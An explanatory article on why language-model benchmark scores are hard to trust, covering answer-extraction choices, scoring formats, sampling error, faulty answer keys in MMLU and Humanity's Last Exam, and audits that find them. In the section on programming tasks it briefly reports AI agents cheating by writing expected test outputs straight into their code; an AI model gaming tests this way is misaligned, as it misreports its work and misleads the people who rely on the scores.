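# Why benchmark scores of large language models are hard to trust: ambiguous answers, weak agreement with human judgement, and overfitting to the test

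## How a language model gets a benchmark score

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Developers and researchers cannot tell how well it does these things by reading its code, so they test it. They usually use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is an *item*, and the score is most often the share of items the model gets right.

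Many people rely on benchmark scores. Companies that build models use them to decide which training data to use and which version to ship, as Nathan Lambert explains in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. Researchers cite a higher score as evidence that a new method works. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. The EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* points out.

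The leading AI companies also have safety frameworks, which are written policies that use tests of dangerous abilities to help decide whether the company may release a model, and with what safeguards. A score that is too high harms a buyer, but a company testing for dangerous abilities should worry more about a score that is too low, because it might then release a model without the safeguards it needs.

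A score can mislead if the answer key is wrong or a question is ambiguous. It also may not track what people can do or would accept. Developers may have fitted the model to the test, and keeping the test secret, the usual remedy, only partly prevents this.

### One item, from prompt to score

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, includes a question about US economic output per person in 1850, in 2011 prices, with four options between about $300 and about $15,000. To test a model, a script first puts the question into a *prompt*, the text that the model receives. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, wrote a prompt for MMLU with instructions both before and after the question and its lettered options to finish with the words "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter in parentheses.

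The model then generates its output, perhaps a few sentences about the nineteenth-century economy followed by "Therefore, the answer is (B)". In a step called *extraction*, the script looks for the answer in that text, usually with a regular expression, which is a search pattern. The *grader*, meaning whatever applies the *answer key* to the output, compares the B with the letter in the key and records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy is the average of these scores over all items.

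Every step involves a choice. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice testing, prints the search patterns it used to find a model's answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. The script first searches for "answer is", then for "Answer:", and then tries two looser patterns. If all of them fail, it picks an answer at random, so a correct answer in unexpected wording is scored as a guess. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a second language model to find the letter in each response, with search patterns as a fallback.

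*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. The researchers ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and, where they could, changed one step at a time. One benchmark's script cut off the output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in the reasoning before its answer, so the script collected empty answers. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before extraction raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens (word fragments) of output, fewer than the hosting service's minimum of 16. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and the model scored 0.3%. With 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. The score also depends on whether unreadable answers are counted. On one task, the script could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the model scored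 100% on readable answers but 0.2% on all answers.

Those are the extreme cases. The median gap from the choice of extraction rule was 1.3 points, and the maximum was 79.7. The team did not test whether its failure rates hold outside cybersecurity. But the effects differ between models, so they also change rankings. When Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models under a common set of rules, nine moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The common rules are also debatable, because they include using a language model as the grader, known as a judge model.

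### The main scoring formats

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade and leave the grader little discretion. But blind guessing earns 25% when there are four options, and the options themselves can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. A language model wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which may have left a detectable pattern. The experiment shows how much information the options carry, but not whether models that can see the question answer in this way.

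A script can also ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, switching to this method raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. Berriche and colleagues see no general reason to prefer either method.

With exact match, the model writes a short answer and the grader compares it with the key as a string of characters, sometimes after tidying both. This is the most common method. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks led from the Oxford Internet Institute, Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that 81.3% used it for at least some items. It typically fails by rejecting a correct answer written in a different format, such as "2.00" where the key has "2$". *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script for maths problems in several languages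 that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. The script would change a German answer of "1.000", which means one thousand, to 1.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compares pattern-based grading with a judge model's verdicts for 36 models on 15 tasks. On open-ended maths problems, Llama-3 70B scored 30.4 points lower under pattern-based grading than under the judge model. It lost 29.0 of those points because it had not put its answers in the requested form. The judge model's verdicts are a fair standard for this comparison because they agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212 human gradings.

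For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of software tests, which runs the model's code and accepts it if the tests pass. The wording of the answer doesn't affect the result, but the tests cover only what their author thought of. Faulty code can pass, and correct code can fail because it differs from the author's solution in some detail, as OpenAI's audits of coding tests found. A model that works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, can also cheat, and Lambert lists cases in which agents wrote the expected test outputs straight into the code.

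A summary or a business report has no single right answer, so people or a judge model rate it. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Judge models are fast, but their agreement with people varies with the task. Giving the judge a reference answer helps a lot. On a set of competition maths problems, Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with a rule-based checker on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model DeepSeek v3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without the key, and 0.98 when it only had to compare them with the key. Agreement was 0.26 for a multiple-choice version of the same problems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to check any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

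Multiple choice is becoming less common in tests of the strongest models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the firm's index, which combines nine benchmarks. None is multiple choice, and most involve software tests or judge models.

### Sampling noise

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes. The score still depends on which items happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of that share is

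$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a 95% confidence interval.

A model that scores 25% on 2,500 items has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,500) = 0.0087, or about 0.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of 23.3% to 26.7%. A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 points, and an interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. Some current benchmarks are much smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine in the Artificial Analysis index, has 66 tasks, so a model that solved half of them in a single run would have a standard error of 6.2 points.

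If two models both score about 80%, each on its own set of 500 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points. The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same 500 items, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and taking the difference item by item removes that shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. A gap then has to exceed about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

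The simple formula understates the standard error when a test contains groups of related questions. MGSM, a maths test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 items carry less information than 2,500 separate problems would. For Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points on MGSM, while the simple formula gave 0.86.

A model's score also varies from run to run. Lambert and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions, which matters when a claim extends beyond the benchmark itself. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can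 differ reliably on the benchmark without differing reliably on that wider population.

Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Four problems that more items do not cure

The standard error measures only sampling noise, and quadrupling the number of items halves it. Adding items of the same kind does not reduce the four problems with benchmark scores, because the new items have the same faults. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, about 5% of the answers for the next 5,000 items from the same writers will probably be wrong too, so the extra items will make the score more precise but won't correct the error.

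A *label error* is an item whose answer key is wrong, such as "What is 7 × 8?" with the key 54. An *ambiguous item* has more than one defensible answer, but the key accepts only some of them. "What is the capital of South Africa?" is ambiguous if the key accepts only Pretoria, since the country has three capitals. These faulty items do the most harm near the top of the scale. Lambert observes that most benchmarks reach *saturation*, the point at which the best models score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart, at 90–95% rather than 100%. By then, a large share of the items these models still get wrong may be faulty, and a model can gain on those only by reproducing the key's mistake.

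Even if the answer key has no errors, a benchmark score may not measure the ability it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called *construct validity*. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle harder ones.

The review's 29 expert reviewers read papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. 53.4% of the papers included evidence that the benchmark measured its target. These figures depend partly on judgement, and agreement between reviewers who coded the same paper was moderate.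 The figures also exclude benchmarks that companies published outside the conferences.

One way to check validity is to see whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as another measure, such as human ratings. *Rank correlation* expresses this agreement as a number from -1 to 1. Kendall's tau, a common formula for it, gives 1 if two measures order four models identically, -1 if the orders are reversed, and 0.67 if only one neighbouring pair changes places. Berriche and colleagues found a tau of only 0.29 between two benchmarks that ask models to rate the severity of software flaws. Roughly one pair of models in three changed order, largely because the benchmarks had incompatible scoring rules.

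*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, as when someone posts exam questions with solutions on a website and a developer later trains on a copy of that site. *Overfitting to a test* means gains on a benchmark that do not carry over to new items of the same kind. For example, a model might gain ten points on the public questions but only two on freshly written ones. Contamination is one cause. Bean and colleagues describe another, which can occur even when no test items leak into the training data. When many developers keep whatever raises a popular score, they end up with methods that suit that particular test.

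The obvious defence is a *holdout set*, a group of items that testers keep secret from model developers so that nobody can fit a model to them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a 2026 NIST programme tests models on data their developers have not seen. Secrecy keeps the items from entering the training data directly, but it does not correct wrong answers in the answer key, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find. It also does not stop a developer from submitting several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. If a model runs only on its developer's own computers, the testers have to send the secret questions there.

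## MMLU: wrong and ambiguous answers in a general knowledge test

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, one of which the answer key marks as correct. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students collected the test's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which is used for US graduate admissions. Other questions came from university courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Teachers and examiners had written the questions for people, and many became incomplete when they were copied from web pages or textbooks into the benchmark.

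### Five kinds of fault

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, sort MMLU's faults into five kinds. The most common is an unclear question. One item on logical fallacies consists only of an argument: all spoiled things are inedible, Timothy is spoiled, so Timothy is inedible. The original source told students to choose the fallacy in the passage, but MMLU omits that instruction. An econometrics item refers to "equation 16" without showing it.

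Some questions have unclear options. In astronomy, some powers of ten lost their formatting, so 10<sup>16</sup> appears as 1016. Other questions have no correct option. In one professional psychology question, this happened because a copying error turned 0.12 into 0.42. Some chemistry questions originally had five options, and the students dropped the correct one when they cut the list to four.

Items can also have several correct answers. In a formal logic item, the answer key marks $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as correct and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as wrong, although both mean "F and L and not C". The key can also be wrong. For a virology item about preventing Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa.

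### Re-annotating 5,700 questions

To estimate how common these faults are, Gema and colleagues drew 100 random items from each subject and had 14 experts check them. The experts judged whether the question and options were clear, then how many options were correct, and finally whether the answer key was correct. They checked the answer in each item's original source but could overrule it. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, contains 5,700 MMLU items with a label for any fault.

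After weighting each subject by its size, the team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU items are faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 items. The answer key was wrong in 33 of them. These were often simple questions, so the team suspects that the errors arose during copying from a textbook's website. In nine subjects, including prehistory and high school geography, the experts found no faults.

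Virology is a small subject, though. Professional law has 1,534 items, and the experts found faults in 18 of the 100 they checked. That implies about 280 faulty law items, or three in ten of all the faulty items in MMLU, while virology accounts for only one in ten.

The estimate depends partly on who did the checking. Three annotators checked the same items in five subjects. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.96 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the 100 high school maths items and disagreed with MMLU-Redux on one, where an annotator had replaced a correct answer key with a wrong one.

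### The highest score a perfect model can expect

Only 1.42% of MMLU items have a wrong key in the strict sense, and other faults do not always lose the model a point. A model that knew every answer could therefore score higher than the roughly 93.5% expected if 6.5% of the keys were wrong. The table gives a rough calculation of its score, assuming that it picks at random when no option is correct and has an even chance of matching the key when several are. On unclear items, the model might always work out what the author meant, or it might do no better than chance.

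| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU items | Points a perfect model would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 0 to 1.85 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 0 to 0.33 |
| No correct answer | 0.62% | 0.47 |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | 0.77 |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 1.42 |
| Total | 6.49% | 2.7 to 4.8 |

On these assumptions, the ceiling is between about 95% and 97%. Vendrow and colleagues give 92.3% as the best MMLU score at the start of 2025. Faulty questions could account for between a third and two-thirds of the 7.7 points missing from that score.

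When scores are near the maximum, faulty items can also determine which model scores higher. Suppose two models both answer 97% of the sound items correctly, which gives each 90.7 points. On the faulty items, one model matches the answer key half the time and the other a quarter of the time. Their total scores are then 93.9% and 92.3%, although they are equally accurate on the sound items. With about 14,000 items in the test set, the standard error of each score is only 0.2 points, so the gap would look reliable.

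Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty items as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic. They suggest that the models had memorised the answer key in training. That is possible, but most of the faulty items in these two subjects have several correct answers (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), and a model can often match the key on such items without having seen it.

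The team also compared the rankings of ten leading models before and after removing the faulty items from five of the worst subjects. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among the ten, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from joint first to fifth. The team reported a larger rise for Llama, from 16th place, because it took the earlier ranks from a leaderboard with dozens of models. Only 43 of the virology items were sound, so the gap between first place (93%) and fifth (91%) is a single question.

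GPT-4's reported score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% after the team removed faulty items, but removing them can't have caused this drop. A model that misses 9% of the subject's 131 items misses about 12, so it can't miss 47 of the 83 sound ones. The two scores must differ in some other way, perhaps because they come from different runs. There is much stronger evidence that faulty items affect the scores themselves. In virology, the ten models scored between 55% and 60% on all items and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones.

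Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors survived in its successor, *MMLU-Pro*. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) created this version by removing trivial and erroneous MMLU questions and adding new ones from other sources, for a total of 12,032.

### Platinum benchmarks: real mistakes hidden among the faulty items

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers often attribute the remaining errors to the answer key and move on to a harder test. To check whether this is justified, Vendrow and colleagues took fifteen older benchmarks, including MMLU's high school maths, and cleaned a sample of each until a score of 100% should have been possible. They call the cleaned samples platinum benchmarks.

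The team gave every question to several leading models and checked by hand those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One deleted question, from the grade-school maths test GSM8K, starts with ten cow stalls and later has twenty. This procedure misses any question on which every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the team's counts of faulty questions are minimums.

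For fourteen of the benchmarks, they could compare the models' errors before and after cleaning. On eight of these, faults in the benchmark caused more than half of the recorded errors. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, the models made an average of 18.8 errors on the 300 original questions and 4.3 on the 273 that remained after cleaning. But on MMLU's high school maths, faults in the benchmark caused only 5% of the errors, so nearly all the wrong answers there were real mistakes by the models.

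Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, took "it" to be the pen rather than the coffee. Another question asked how many six-seat buses were needed to carry 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly got 737, then rounded up to 738 although 737 was already a whole number. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

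### Humanity's First Exam: right once or right every time

Those models date from early 2025 or before. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested their successors on easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 items in 136 families of four close variants. In one item, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The team ran 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic six times on every item.

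Most benchmarks report the chance that a single run is correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that at least one of four runs is correct, and the chance that all four are. Suppose a model answers an item correctly in five of its six runs. Its single-run accuracy is 83%. Any four of the six runs must include a correct one, so its chance of being right at least once is 100%. Its chance of being right all four times is

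$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}} = \frac{5}{15} = 33\%$$

The strictest measure requires four correct runs on each of the four items in a family, or sixteen correct answers in total.

| Model | Single run | At least one of four runs | All four runs | All sixteen runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
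| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.4 points on a single run and by 18.7 points on the strictest measure. The gap widens partly because one failure in sixteen fails the whole family. The wider gap still matters to anyone who wants to use a model for a routine task without checking every answer. Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects.

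A benchmark like this needs an unusually accurate answer key. If the key to one item is wrong, a model that always answers correctly still loses that item and, on the strictest measure, the whole family. If 6.49% of the items had faults that caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a pessimistic assumption for MMLU, about 24% of families would contain at least one such item (1 − 0.9351<sup>4</sup>). A perfectly reliable model would then score only 76%, and the scores would not show the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

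Kelly and colleagues therefore discarded 179 of their 315 question families. They first dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people had solved the original question. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251, mostly for ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. This high rate is less surprising given that the team had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, and selecting for difficulty also selects faulty questions. Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem.

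The cleaning was probably not perfect. People tried only the original question in each family, so the other three-quarters of the items depend on the audit. Another model reviewed the wrong answers and judged about 3% of them to be possibly correct. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. The auditors had found its answer key unambiguous, so the models may share a real weakness, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern.

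### Finding suspect items from the models' answers

Checking questions by hand is slow, and even MMLU-Redux covers only about 40% of the test set. Gema and colleagues tried using language models from 2024 to find the faulty items. Given passages retrieved from the web, Claude 3 Opus caught 84% of them, but it also flagged many sound items.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start instead from a table that records which models got which items right. They borrow a method from the statistics of school exams. Reporting a model's average score as a summary of its ability implies that the items measure a single ability. With a few technical assumptions, it follows that the chance of a correct answer has the form

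$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a unit more able has a 73% chance. Since the chance rises with ability on every item, a model that gets one item right is more likely to get any other item right too. Every pair of items should therefore have a correlation of zero or more.

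A wrong answer key breaks this pattern. If the key to "What is 7 × 8?" is 54, strong models lose the point for answering 56, while a weak model occasionally gains it by answering 54. Success on this item then correlates negatively with success on the others. Truong and colleagues averaged each item's correlations with all the other items in its benchmark and sent the items with the lowest averages to people who knew the subject.

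They applied this to nine benchmarks, four of them drawn from MMLU, and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real fault. The rate was lower on the other eight. For comparison, an earlier audit had found faults in 88 of 997 GSM8K items, so an item picked at random from that test would have about a 9% chance of having a known fault.

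The method also found faults that earlier checks had missed. It led the reviewer of GSM8K to 16 more faulty items. Some of the faults it found were grading errors, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". In clinical knowledge, the MMLU-Redux experts had found only one fault in 100 items, but two licensed medical professionals who reviewed the flagged items for Truong and colleagues describe several kinds of fault, including an answer key that has blood lactate falling during intense exercise. The 6.49% estimate may therefore be too low in specialist subjects.

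The method works less well if a benchmark measures several abilities. A model that is good at law and poor at algebra can produce negative correlations between sound items. The method also needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, but many benchmarks have results for fewer. Models trained on similar data also tend to make similar mistakes. If the strongest models have memorised a wrong answer from the key, the item will look normal. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many faulty items the method missed. On GSM8K, each statistic the team tried found many faulty items early in its list but few later, and different statistics missed different items.

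### Questions on which experts disagree

Cleaning a benchmark means removing or relabelling items without a single clear answer. Some items are badly written, but others concern matters on which competent people disagree. Gema and colleagues observe that legal principles are open to interpretation, so a law question often has no definitive answer. The experts found more than one correct option in 11 of the 100 law items. Two reputable sources gave conflicting answers to a question about how corrupt people considered Ethiopia's political parties in 2013. Truong and colleagues found items in MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, whose options were so similar that experts would have to debate best practice. Some reasoning questions in a Thai exam depended on cultural norms.

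Many disputes go away once the question contains enough information. A law question can name the jurisdiction, and one MMLU item on informal carers adds "as of 2020". People can also disagree about a question that has a clear answer. Of the 248 wrong answers that people gave to the candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, a reviewer attributed 244 to simple human error.

But some loss seems likely, and the audits don't measure it, because none of them separates poor wording from reasonable disagreement. The platinum project made its largest deletion in VQA v2.0, a set of questions about pictures. The test originally came with ten people's answers to each question and scored a model by how far it agreed with them. Vendrow and colleagues replaced these with one answer per question and discarded 352 of 600 questions. Many were probably unanswerable, like one that asks whether a baby is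 wearing socks when the picture doesn't show it. Even so, the new version no longer allows for differences of opinion.

Deleting every law question with a fault label would remove about 18% of them, mostly ones with more than one defensible answer. The remaining questions would measure knowledge of settled rules more accurately but reveal less about how a model handles unsettled ones. MMLU-Redux keeps the faulty questions and labels each by type of fault, so a tester can drop those with a wrong answer key and accept any correct option where there are several.

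## Humanity's Last Exam: how choosing hard questions gathers faulty ones

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released it in January 2025, when the leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which appeared in *Nature* a year after the release, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built HLE.

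Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% are on mathematics. About three-quarters ask for a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. A judge model compares each response with the answer key. The judge is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, so a model that answers correctly when the key is wrong should be marked wrong.

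### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

To check that each question was hard, the submission website put it to several of the best models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

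The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Human reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers took the public questions and a private set. An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the preprint that accompanied the release, reports 3,000 public questions rather than 2,500.

Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The rewards attracted experts, but they also gave contributors a reason to keep rewriting a question until the models failed. The organisers encouraged some rewriting, for example when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. But a contributor who tries many versions may end up with one that the models fail because it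 contains a mistake.

The rules asked for original, precise questions with a single clear answer that a quick web search would not find. Every reviewer had a graduate degree in a relevant field. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and its author could improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. But the reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the rules, and they could skip a full check of the author's reasoning if it would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

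After the release, the organisers paid outsiders to report errors and checked each report by hand. They also looked for questions that models could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reports that the team replaced some of the removed questions with others held in reserve.

### Why the difficulty check favours wrong keys

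*Adversarial filtering* means keeping only the questions that current models fail. It can also keep questions whose answer keys are wrong, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong, and the filter cannot distinguish this from a real failure.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 2,000 questions, of which 5% have wrong answer keys. The models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but match a wrong key only 5% of the time.

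- Of the 1,900 sound questions, the models fail 20%, so 380 pass the filter.
- Of the 100 questions with wrong keys, the models "fail" 95%, so 95 pass the filter.

The filter therefore keeps 475 questions, and 95 of them, or 20%, have wrong keys. The share has quadrupled although nobody has made a new mistake. In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with wrong keys, *a* is the models' accuracy on sound questions and *m* is the rate at which they match wrong keys, the share after filtering is

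$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

The problem gets worse as models improve. If models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only 95 sound questions would pass the filter, along with 95 that have wrong answer keys, so half of the benchmark would be faulty. Human review can reduce the share of faulty questions, but only if reviewers check the answers. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys in the original example and kept every sound question, about 11% of the remaining questions would still be faulty.

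Ambiguous questions get through in the same way, because a model may choose a defensible answer that the author did not have in mind.

### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of part of HLE. It had found some of the chemistry and biology questions puzzling while testing its agents on them. The audit covered the 321 questions in these subjects that had no images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). An agent called Crow compared the answers and the reasoning given for them with published research, and independent experts also assessed them.

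FutureHouse concluded that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers, or about 93 questions, directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. The literature supported around half of the answers. FutureHouse classed the remaining fifth as "nuanced" because whether the answer was correct depended on how one interpreted the question. Many of these would count as ambiguous.

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble. Published tables of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, omit it. FutureHouse called the question trivia rather than research, and blamed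 many such trick questions on the requirement that the models get them wrong.

Another question concerned how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose glass ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer in the key is one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as applying the one-hour limit only to vials, and an outside expert agreed that an ampoule's contents should be used at once. The auditors traced the confusion to a likely source, a presentation slide on a California regulator's website, and noted that AI research tools often repeat the error after finding the slide. A model can therefore match a wrong key without having seen HLE, by relying on the source that probably misled the question's writer.

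A third case is harder to settle. The question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the key says nectar. FutureHouse could find no such record, but the question writer's explanation mentions several papers. Failing to find a paper is weaker evidence than finding one that contradicts the key. The question writer also expected people to eliminate several options because they name foods found only in New Zealand, which has no snakeflies, but that still leaves both fungus and nectar.

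FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

### The makers' estimate: 15% to 18%

HLE's makers responded by adding their own figures to their paper. Before the release, they had recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. Authors, organisers and auditors discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The team used the first round to find common faults, removed or revised similar questions, and then audited a new sample. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI estimate from this work that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. Each sample had 200 questions, so sampling noise alone would give the estimate a margin of error of about five points either way.

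A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, where FutureHouse had found the most problems, put the disagreement rate at about 18%. The makers found that the rate rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They argue that this explains much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's, since a single reviewer may not know of the decades-old paper that supports an answer. Some questions also draw on the contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so looking for independent proof of the answer is the wrong way to check them.

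The first argument is persuasive, so 29% is probably too high an estimate of the share of wrong answer keys. In the other two, the makers partly concede FutureHouse's point. HLE's answers are described as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that outside experts can confirm only by asking its author does not meet that standard. The makers also compare their rates with how often doctors disagree over complex cases. Such disagreement is normal in medicine, but it is a reason to leave a question out of a test that accepts only one answer.

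Even the lower estimate, 15.4%, is more than double the 6.5% of items that Gema and colleagues found faulty in MMLU. But HLE's contributors need not have been unusually careless, because a modest error rate among the submissions could produce either estimate. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts passed the difficulty check. If models match a wrong key 5% of the time and reviewers remove faulty and sound questions at the same rate, wrong keys in only about 3% of the attempts would produce a final rate of 15.4%, and about 6% would produce 29%. This calculation is rough, because many attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

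### A re-check of all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the entire public set. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the author's reasoning separately. Several models then tried each question eight times, which helped to identify cases where the models' answers differed from the answer key. In-house experts made the final decision. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections that preserved what it was meant to test.

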